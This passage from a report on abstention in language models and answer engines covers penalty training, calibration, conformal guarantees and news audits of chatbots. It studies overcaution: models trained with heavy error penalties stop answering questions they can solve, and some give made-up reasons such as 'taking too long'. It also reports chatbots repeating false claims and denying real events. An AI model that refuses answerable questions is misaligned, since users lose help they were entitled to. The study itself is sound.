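Training with a penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but lost 19 right answers, which is still worthwhile for someone who loses 10 points per error. The penalties between 1 and 10 added little. By these figures, the model trained with L = 1 also scores slightly higher than the others when each error loses 2 or 5 points.

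To see which right answers were lost, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the L = 0 model did on the problems that each of the other models usually declined. It solved 34% of those declined by the L = 1 model and 75% of those declined by the L = 10 model, compared with 88% of all problems. A 75% chance of being right is too low to justify answering at L = 10, so most of those abstentions were reasonable, but some were not. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, the L = 10 model declined about 70% of the time on a few puzzles that the L = 0 model always solved.

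An operator with several such models can query the most cautious one first and pass each question it abstains on to the next. With the models ordered from L = 10 down to L = 1, this method answered 88.5% of MATH questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, almost the same as the L = 1 model alone.

On medical questions, a smaller model trained with L = 5 answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. With L = 10, it abstained on 99.6%. That may be close to the best policy, because at L = 10 the model should answer only when it is more than 91% likely to be right, and few of its answers are. Before the penalty training, telling the model that it would lose 5 points for an error instead of 1 slightly lowered its abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, so its later caution came from the training.

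### How a heavy penalty silences a model

Other models have stopped answering questions they could answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model initially got 70% of its answers right, so answering everything lost points on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. It went on answering nearly everything at penalties below that, but at a penalty four times as high it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had earlier solved on all eight attempts.

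The average reward explains why this can happen. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and L = 4.5. Its average score per question depends on its policy:

- answer everything: 0.55 − 4.5 × 0.45 = −1.48
- abstain on everything: 0
- answer only the easy half: 0.5 × (0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1) = 0.225

The third policy is best, but the model must first learn to tell the two kinds of question apart. Learning to abstain more often on both kinds is easier and immediately raises the average reward. With L = 1, answering everything would earn +0.10, and there would be no pressure to abstain more on both kinds.

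*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, the push from the reward is proportional to a × (1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The push shrinks because a model that never answers gets no feedback showing that it would have been right. Developers often add a term to the reward that holds the model close to its original behavior, but the same factor weakens that term.

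Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

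This failure looks like progress on the usual training chart, because the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero as the model stops answering. A developer should plot coverage alongside reward, and regularly force the model to answer some questions it used to get right.

A heavy penalty doesn't always have this result. On Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the L = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% by the end, although the L = 20 model never recovered.

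### When the size of the penalty disappears

GRPO, a common training method, divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer then counts as −2.65 and each abstention as +0.38, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that once answers become rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the model learns a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, whatever threshold the developer intended.

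TruthRL, an earlier method with three rewards, already uses a penalty of 1, so this problem doesn't affect it. *TIAR* (2026) modifies TruthRL by basing the reward for abstaining on the model's other attempts at the same question. The reward is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The threshold is still 50%, but needless abstentions now lose points.

### One model for every penalty

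A single model that takes the threshold from its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train such a model on mathematics problems, assigning each a random threshold and the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0.

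Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. Their single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points over a range where the separate models' rates differed by 34. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties used, did slightly better than the single model, which had therefore mostly learned to act on the average penalty. The models in Moon's small training experiments also failed to learn the general rule reliably.

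*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of the method used by Wu and colleagues largely to the division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty had no effect on them. Without the division, however, the huge penalties at thresholds near 1 dominate training. The paper's method therefore starts with the error-penalty scale and gradually shifts to the centered scale, which has the same threshold but no penalty above one point.

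Qwen3-4B was trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. With the older methods, changing the threshold had little effect. This is the clearest evidence so far that one model can learn to adjust its caution. But 81% is well short of the requested 90%, so at L = 9 a program that always abstained would probably score higher.

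Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the objective itself. They first gave abstentions a reward c between 0 and 1, right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In a maze task with a safe exit in place of abstention, ordinary training almost never led to the exit at c = 0.1 and always did at every value tested from 0.3 up. Their replacement is to maximize

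(1 − c) × log(probability of a right answer) + c × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

As right answers become rare, the first term falls without limit, which strongly pushes a model that has nearly stopped answering to start again. But this objective no longer has a clean threshold for answering. If an answer would be right with probability q, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), or always if q is at least c. At c = 0.8, a model that maximizes the objective would still answer a quarter of the questions it has only a 20% chance of getting right.

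The method worked well on mathematics. Arora and colleagues described the desired caution in words, using five levels that ended with "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a set of competition problems, the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9% and lowered right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

### Training the confidence score

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and separate software then withholds any answer whose confidence falls below the threshold. The model therefore can't learn during training to abstain on every question.

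R-Tuning, an older version of this idea, uses examples instead of rewards. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, each training example contains the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the original model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it had not.

RLCR, a more recent method, rewards the model for being right and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. Wu and colleagues use the same reward, which, as shown earlier, amounts to averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds. Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score, because the Brier score alone can favor bad answers given with low confidence. With their weighting, the 7-billion-parameter model that had collapsed under a direct penalty ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But they read the model's confidence from its internal states and did not test confidence stated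 in words.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA. The net scores in this table are calculated from their published results for the model when it answers only if it is at least 50% confident.

| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | Net score, mathematics | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Net score, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
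| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | −37 | 6% | −80 |
| Qwen3-4B with confidence reward | 40% | +18 | 6% | −40 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | +40 | 44% | +17 |

Training with a reward only for right answers gave 36% accuracy in mathematics and a net score of −25, so the trained model's gain came mostly from better confidence. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The SimpleQA scores only partly support this, since the trained model halved its loss but still scored far worse than it would have by always abstaining.

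*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* rewards ranking instead of calibration. Each answer's weight in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is its reward if it is right and its penalty if it is wrong. With ten answers, the most confident one gains or loses 2.93 points and the least confident one 0.10. Using AURC directly would penalize errors without rewarding right answers. Because the weights depend on rank, the method ranks 1,536 answers to 48 questions together at each step.

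Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, reached an AURC of 0.44, compared with 0.51 for RLCR and 0.56 for training for right answers alone. At half coverage, its selective risk was 43%, compared with 50% for RLCR and 58% for training for right answers alone. RLCR was much better calibrated, with an error of 5 percentage points compared with 24 for the new method, so an operator should set the new method's threshold from test data rather than take its stated percentages literally. On mathematics, the new method's lead over RLCR was smaller, with an AURC of 0.24 compared with 0.26.

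### Which design wins

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared trained models with filters on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways to follow a threshold in the prompt, using thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. The calibrated filter used the original model's P(True) score, recalibrated on 500 questions. The learned selector used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers to predict which were right. The table gives scores in points per 100 questions on the centered scale, averaged over the two test thresholds.

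| Method | Score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.1 | 79% | 43% |
| Four trained models | −2.7 to +0.9 | 28% to 46% | 22% to 31% |
| Calibrated filter | +2.4 | 20% | 23% |
| Learned selector | +4.2 | 31% | 15% |

At 0.65, the selector and the filter both answered about 40% of questions, but the selector's risk was 16% and the filter's was 23%. At 0.85, the filter answered only two questions, while the selector answered 21% of them at a risk of 11%. The selector outperformed the filter in all three training runs, and its advantage remained after a person checked some of the grading.

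Differences among the four trained models varied too much between runs to show which training choices helped. One model used a fixed penalty regardless of what the prompt requested, yet its coverage fell by about 2 percentage points at the stricter threshold, as much as that of its counterpart whose penalties matched the prompt. This drop is therefore not evidence that the matching penalties worked. Each model also trained on only 504 questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what longer training could do.

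On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues' separate models did better than an RLCR model that answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold matching the model it was compared with.

| Threshold | Lead of the separate model, points per 100 problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.3 |
| 50% | +1.5 |
| 67% | +4.4 |
| 83% | +4.0 |
| 91% | +18.6 |

The last lead looks so large partly because these scores use the error-penalty scale. It would be 1.7 points on the centered scale. The RLCR model answered 87% of problems at both the 67% and 83% thresholds, but only 45% at 91%. Its stated confidence seems to have bunched at a few values, which leaves few operating points. Recalibrating the confidence might have helped at the strictest threshold.

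Arora and colleagues found that on mathematics, too, their single model gave more right answers than RLCR with a cutoff and had a lower error rate.

For factual questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the best evidence therefore favors a filter, preferably with a learned selector. For mathematics, a filter works about as well as training the model to abstain when errors carry no penalty, but training works better when the penalty is large. None of these experiments compares the methods of He and colleagues or Arora and colleagues with separate models or a learned selector, so a single adjustable model may be as good as either.

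### New wording and new subjects

Like Moon's trained model, Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was sensitive to wording. Before any penalty training, it answered 91% of the questions it could answer, but only 51% when the prompt gave it the option to abstain. A developer should therefore test a trained model with prompts that differ from those used in training.

A model's stated reasons for abstaining do little to show whether it should have abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles and found that 59% cited time or effort, such as "This is taking too long." Similar remarks appeared on puzzles that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

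Results on new question sets are mixed. On a different set of medical questions, 86% of the answers from the medical model trained with L = 5 were right, compared with 87% on the original set. Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. It scored −1.2 points per 100 questions, which was better than the calibrated filter's −3.1 but worse than always abstaining. At the 0.85 threshold, 34% of its answers were wrong, when at most 15% should have been.

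*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* tested its HotPotQA model on medical exam questions, with a threshold chosen on separate questions to give 75% accuracy. The model answered only 3% of the 1,273 test questions (about 38) and got 79% of those right. RLCR answered 1.4% (about 18) and got 72% right. These are too few answers to show that either method would reliably meet the target.

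## Setting the answer threshold in a search-based answer engine

An answer engine has more choices than a model working from memory. If its first search finds too little, it can search again, answer part of the question, show links without an answer, or decline. It can also go wrong in more ways, because the search may miss the page with the answer, two pages may disagree, or the model may misread a page that has the answer. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these failures, so an operator needs to know both how sure the model is and whether the sources settle the question.

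### Whether the sources settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Checking sufficiency doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an engine can do it for every question. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labeled examples.

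Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four that had no answer. Telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency check wouldn't catch the altered passage either, because the passage contains an answer, though a wrong one. The engine would have to compare sources or judge how reliable they are.

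The model's confidence and the state of the sources call for different responses:

| | Sources settle the question | Sources don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | Answer and cite the source | Search again, or answer and note that no source supports it |
| Model is unsure | Reread the source | Search again, answer in part, show links or decline |

Declining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient to answer a question would be too strict. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Often the models had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed between two options or used what they had learned to fill a gap in the text.

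Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict errors. On HotPotQA, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5% over using confidence alone, at about 70% coverage. For the smaller Gemma 27B on Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, adding the label did not improve accuracy.

The label may matter more when search quality drops. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) set thresholds for a small question-answering system and then made its searches worse. With a threshold on final confidence alone, 12.2% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 1% when the system also checked the retrieved text. The experiment deliberately made unsupported answers look confident, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

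### Whether more text leads to more wrong answers

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that fall is welcome because the text supplied answers the models had lacked, so questions that have no answer give a clearer test.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used unanswerable questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and similar questions that have answers. With search, nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 56% to 69%. Their average abstention rate on the unanswerable ones fell from 54% to 48%, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for almost two thirds of that fall. For the other eight, the rate fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on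 average.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found the opposite effect for a first search. The study tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions were about features that the game's wiki covered only after the date of the searchable copy.

| Setup | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
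| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Differences in the kind of question probably explain much of the disagreement. A model can often detect without searching that a question about tiger eggs rests on a mistake, and search results only make it more likely to miss the mistake. A question about copper horse armor looks ordinary until the search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond armor but none on copper.

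Both studies found that repeated searching made models less likely to abstain. In Thakur and colleagues' test, two further searches lowered correct abstention by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than 1 point. One model correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature after the first search, then found a page about a similar creature and answered from that.

Missing evidence can also lead a model to deny that something exists. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give no protection, although the game had since added it. Thakur and colleagues count such denials separately from abstentions, because failing to find a page about something doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

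Web pages rarely state that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that pages indicating this made up only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved evidence indicated that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when it all seemed to support an answer. Telling models that they could abstain raised their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50% to 60% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 1.5 points.

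Training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of a small Qwen model trained to abstain. It abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the original model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. The training had moved the model to a more cautious operating point without making it better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

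### What errors and non-answers cost

Suppose a right answer is worth V, a wrong one costs W and a non-answer costs N. As points, these are V, −W and −N, so the general formula for a correctness threshold says to answer when the probability p of being right satisfies:

p > (W − N) / (V + W)

With V = 2, W = 10 and N = 1, the threshold is 9/12, or 75%. If N is 6, the threshold falls to 4/12, or 33%. If a non-answer is as bad as an error, the threshold is zero and the engine should answer every query.

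The threshold depends on whether the operator counts its own losses or the user's. A user who acts on a wrong answer bears most of the harm, and may lose only a minute to a non-answer. The operator may lose that user to a competitor, along with the income from later visits, so it may set the penalty for a non-answer at 6 where the user would set it at 1. The engine will then give an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. By the user's figures, that answer has an expected value of −4, compared with −1 for a non-answer. Every answer with between a 33% and 75% chance of being right leaves the user worse off on average than a non-answer would.

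A high value of N can sometimes be in the user's interest. Suppose a user who gets no answer will trust another source that is right half the time. The user's expected loss from the non-answer is then 4, and the threshold is 50%. In general, if the user will otherwise trust another source, the engine should answer when it is more likely to be right than that source. The operator needs evidence of what users do after a non-answer, because without it the operator could use this argument to justify answering almost anything.

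### Searching again, answering in part and showing links

The same values can be used to decide whether to search again. Suppose the engine's answer has a 60% chance of being right and another search lowers the total value by 0.2. Half the time, the search raises that chance to 95%, and the engine answers, for an expected value of 1.4. The other half, it lowers the chance to 25%, and the engine declines, for −1. After subtracting 0.2 for the search, the average is 0, which is better than the −1 from declining at once.

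But if the search raises the model's confidence while the true chance of a correct answer stays at 60%, the engine will answer at an expected loss of 3. The results on repeated searching make this a real risk, so an operator should measure accuracy separately for answers that took one, two or three searches.

A non-answer does less harm when it comes with useful links. If the links lower N from 1 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 75% to 80%, so an engine with good links should answer slightly fewer questions directly. Jürgens and colleagues do something similar with chemical identifications, keeping the rejected ones as lower-confidence candidates that an expert can examine.

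A partial answer is appropriate when the sources support only some parts of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions with reference text that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the text covers only the first two. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the text and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but Llama then also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

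The remaining errors mostly overstated the source. For example, a model replied that the required score was 6.5 when, according to the source, most programs require 6.5. Haiku, as the grader, found an added or overstated claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When a stronger grader checked the same answers, the rates were 17% and 19%. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but it shows why an evaluator should grade each part separately. A single grade for the whole reply, even one that allows half credit as in CRAG, doesn't show which part the engine got wrong.

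### Three ways to state the goal

An operator can try to minimize cost, cap the selective risk or guarantee a level of coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that all three goals lead to the same kind of cut-off rule. The goals differ in where the cut-off falls and in what happens when questions get harder.

Suppose an engine receives 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 500 questions, 80% on each of 300 and 40% on each of 200. On a harder day, these groups contain 200, 300 and 500 questions. The table shows the engine's coverage and selective risk with the best cut-off for each goal on each day.

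| Goal | Usual day | Harder day |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize cost (threshold 75%) | 80% coverage, 10.6% risk | 50% coverage, 14.0% risk |
| Keep risk at or below 5% | 50% coverage, 5.0% risk | 20% coverage, 5.0% risk |
| Answer 90% of questions | 90% coverage, 16.1% risk | 90% coverage, 34.4% risk |

A coverage guarantee is the most dangerous goal, because users get more errors whenever questions get harder. An operator who promises that the engine will nearly always answer has in effect chosen it.

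A cap on risk protects users better and doesn't require putting a number on how bad a non-answer is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer a cap for that reason, and point out how hard it would be to do this for an autopilot handing control back to a driver. But a cap limits only the average risk across the answers given, so an engine can stay under it while giving some answers that are probably wrong.

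An operator who sets the threshold to minimize harm to users judges each answer separately and avoids that problem, but needs well-calibrated probabilities and honest estimates of how much wrong answers and abstentions harm users. The operator can combine the two approaches by setting the threshold from those estimates and adding a cap on risk as a safeguard.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

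A threshold that meets a risk cap on test questions may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this:

1. The engine answers a set of questions with known answers, and the evaluator sorts its answers by confidence.
2. The evaluator tries a threshold in the middle and counts the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, the evaluator calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If the rate were any higher, so few errors would be very unlikely.
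4. If the limit is below the cap, the evaluator tries a lower threshold to answer more questions. Otherwise, the evaluator tries a higher one.
5. The search keeps halving the range, and the evaluator divides the permitted chance of failure equally among all the thresholds tried.

With 1,000 questions, the search takes ten tries. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, each try is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure. Suppose 100 answers score above a threshold and all are correct. The upper limit b on the risk then satisfies (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.005, so b is about 5.2%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% would take about 530 answers, all correct.

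The method worked well for an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures. With risk capped at 1% and a 0.1% chance of exceeding that cap, it kept 79% coverage on new pictures, with a risk of 0.92%.

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a system with two thresholds. The system first answers from memory if it is confident enough. Otherwise it searches, and it abstains if it is still too unsure. Testing pairs of thresholds together keeps more answers than setting each one separately. The paper allowed a 10% chance that the error rate would exceed its cap, and in repeated trials with two small models on TriviaQA, this happened less than 10% of the time. The guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. The grading program accepted any answer similar enough to the reference, so a wrong answer with similar wording could pass.

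Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use a simpler rule. With n calibration questions and E wrong answers above the threshold, they choose the lowest threshold for which:

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the target error rate

For 999 questions and a target of 5%, the rule permits 49 wrong answers. But the target is a share of all questions, so an engine that answers only a fifth of them could meet it with a selective risk of 25%. The basic guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from any one set may miss the target.

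In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first set the share of questions to answer, then derive a minimum accuracy for the answers given. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 calibration questions, and a threshold that lets through half of its answers keeps 75% of the right ones. The formula then gives a minimum accuracy of about 90%. It treats the 60% accuracy on the calibration questions as exact, so the result is less reliable when there are few calibration questions.

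No guarantee can make up for a poor confidence score. *SURE-RAG* (2026) sorts evidence into supporting, refuting and insufficient. Its selective risk was 17% at 30% coverage and 35% at 50% coverage. Under strict risk limits, its coverage was too low to be useful.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble a random draw from the same pool as the calibration questions. An election, a product launch or a new group of users can break that assumption overnight. In the example above, the 75% threshold would meet an 11% risk cap on the usual day but not on the harder one, because the mix of questions had changed, even though every stated probability was still correct.

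The pages can change too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that guarantees of this type failed when the questions changed or distracting material was present. An operator can recalibrate regularly on recent questions, but users can report errors only in the answers they saw. To find out whether the threshold has become too strict, the operator also has to grade answers that the engine withheld.

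### One threshold for unequal stakes

An answer engine can meet a cap on average risk and still have a dangerously high error rate in one category. Suppose it gives 900 answers about entertainment with a 2% error rate and 100 about medicine with a 30% error rate. It makes 48 errors in 1,000 answers, which is within a 5% cap.

A single threshold has a similar problem. If V = 2 and N = 1, the threshold should be 25% for an entertainment question with an error penalty of 2, and 94% for a medical question with an error penalty of 50. With a shared threshold of 75%, the engine would withhold many harmless answers about films and release medical answers with an 80% chance of being right, whose expected value is −8.4.

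Separate thresholds solve this only if the engine classifies each question correctly. A question about grapefruit juice may concern breakfast or a drug interaction. When the category is unclear, the stricter threshold is safer. Each category also needs its own calibration questions, which are often scarce for the most serious categories.

### Long answers with many claims

If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being right. A threshold that works for one-line answers is therefore too lenient for each claim in a long answer.

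Chen and colleagues tested a method that splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. They set the threshold to reach a chosen probability that all the remaining claims are true. When that probability was high, the method often deleted every claim, and an empty answer counts as factual under the usual measure. They therefore also report how often any claims remain and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. Deleting a claim can also remove a condition that made another claim true, so an evaluator should grade the final text as well as the separate claims.

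### Scores that move with each update

A new model may assign 90% confidence to answers that the old one gave 70%, so a threshold of 75% would start releasing them even if they were no more accurate. Much smaller changes can also have a large effect. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept eight small models and their questions the same and varied only the precision of the stored numbers, which operators often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls randomness.

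The models returned sets of possible answers, and the researchers chose a threshold so that 90% of the sets would include the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, 90.2% did when the models ran with the same settings used for calibration, but only 63.9% did on average when the settings differed. Some changes in settings did little harm, and some made the sets larger than necessary, so an operator can't apply a standard correction.

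Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a safer method, which calibrates a threshold for every expected setting and uses the most cautious one. An operator who did the same in an answer engine would give up some coverage. The operator could instead rerun the calibration questions before each change to the model, its instructions or the search system. The answer key also needs updating, because some right answers will have changed since the last run.

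## Finding out how often deployed answer engines decline, and why

An operator can make its own engine answer every test question and then see which answers its confidence threshold would withhold. Outsiders see only what the public service returns, which gives them a single operating point and no confidence scores, but they can still ask a fixed list of questions and count how many the service declines. Several news and fact-checking organizations have done this, mostly as a by-product of counting false answers.

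### Asking a live service the same questions

How often an answer engine declines depends on the questions it is asked. An engine that answers every question about capital cities may decline a third of those about this morning's rumors, so the test questions should resemble the ones the evaluator cares about.

Measuring how often a service declines takes many questions if declines are rare. If a service declines none of 300 questions, its true decline rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one, because a service that declines one wording will often decline the others.

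Repeating the questions shows whether the service is consistent. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover 22 questions with up to 70 replies to each from every chatbot. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and gets 50 non-answers, which is an average of 5% however they are spread across the questions. If the service declined the same five questions every time, it probably has a rule about their topic or never finds the evidence. If it declined 50 questions once each, it may be close to its threshold on all of them or vary at random.

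Runs spread over weeks mix random variation with real change. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that chatbots start citing new fact checks as they appear and that operators keep adjusting their models. Replies can also vary with the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations. An evaluator who wants to measure random variation should therefore repeat the questions within a few hours, from a fresh account with the same settings.

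### Abstention, refusal or something else

The evaluator then has to code each reply, and the wording doesn't always give the reason for a non-answer. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight search tools, and it published the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Google's Gemini declined questions that seemed to concern politics, replying that it couldn't help with elections and political figures "right now" and that it sometimes made mistakes. A policy about the topic triggered these replies, so they are refusals, but the policy's stated purpose was to avoid errors.

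An outsider can investigate why a service declined a question by changing one thing at a time. If the service answers a similar question about a football club, the topic was probably the obstacle. If it answers once the evaluator pastes in the relevant page, it probably lacked evidence. If it gives the right answer when told to guess, its threshold for answering had blocked a correct answer. None of these checks is conclusive, because even small prompt changes that should make no difference can alter how often a model abstains, as Moon's experiments showed.

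The evaluator should code a denial of a real event as a wrong answer, even if it looks cautious. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) describes a test in which the magazine *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and one reply was "That didn't happen."

Hedges can also come too late in a reply to help the reader. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI treated the false story as a genuine magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such replies as successes.

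### Whether declining counts as a failure

The same replies can produce very different headline figures, depending on how declined replies are counted. An early NewsGuard audit put 570 prompts about Russian disinformation to ten chatbots. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 181 replies repeated the false claim (29 of them with a disclaimer), 245 debunked it and 144 declined. NewsGuard grouped the 144 with the replies that contained no misinformation, and so counted 32% of all replies as bad.

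Later, in its regular audits, NewsGuard instead counted non-answers together with false claims in a "fail rate." By that rule, 57% of the same 570 replies would have failed. The fail rate is 100% minus accuracy, so it rewards guessing just as accuracy does. Readers need to look at the false claims separately.

Other organizations treat non-answers in different ways. The Tow Center gave them a separate label. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which counts refusals but leaves them out of the quality ratings. NPR checked whether each reply began with a direct and accurate answer, analyzed the claim accurately, and reached the right conclusion. A bare "I don't know" would fail all three tests, which NPR codes as a complete failure.

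| Audit | Sample | Treatment of a non-answer | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, Russian claims | 570 replies, 10 chatbots | Grouped with accurate replies | 25% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 30 prompts for each of 10 chatbots | Part of the fail rate | 0% |
| Tow Center, February 2025 | 1,600 replies, 8 tools | Separate label | None for ChatGPT, more than half for Copilot |
| EBU and BBC, May to June 2025 | 3,113 questions, 4 assistants | Left out of the ratings | 0.5% |

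Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* takes a less numerical approach. It lists communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations under transparency, one of its five criteria, and separately assesses whether a model recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date. A good "I don't know" could therefore earn credit. In the first results, chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. One abandoned a coherent answer, a malfunction that shouldn't count as abstention.

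### From 31% to zero in a year

The best-known evidence that chatbots have stopped declining to answer comes from NewsGuard's regular audit, the *AI False Claims Monitor*. Analysts choose ten false claims then circulating and write three prompts about each. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Non-responses include both "I do not have enough context to make a judgment," which is an abstention, and "I cannot provide an answer to this question," which could be a refusal.

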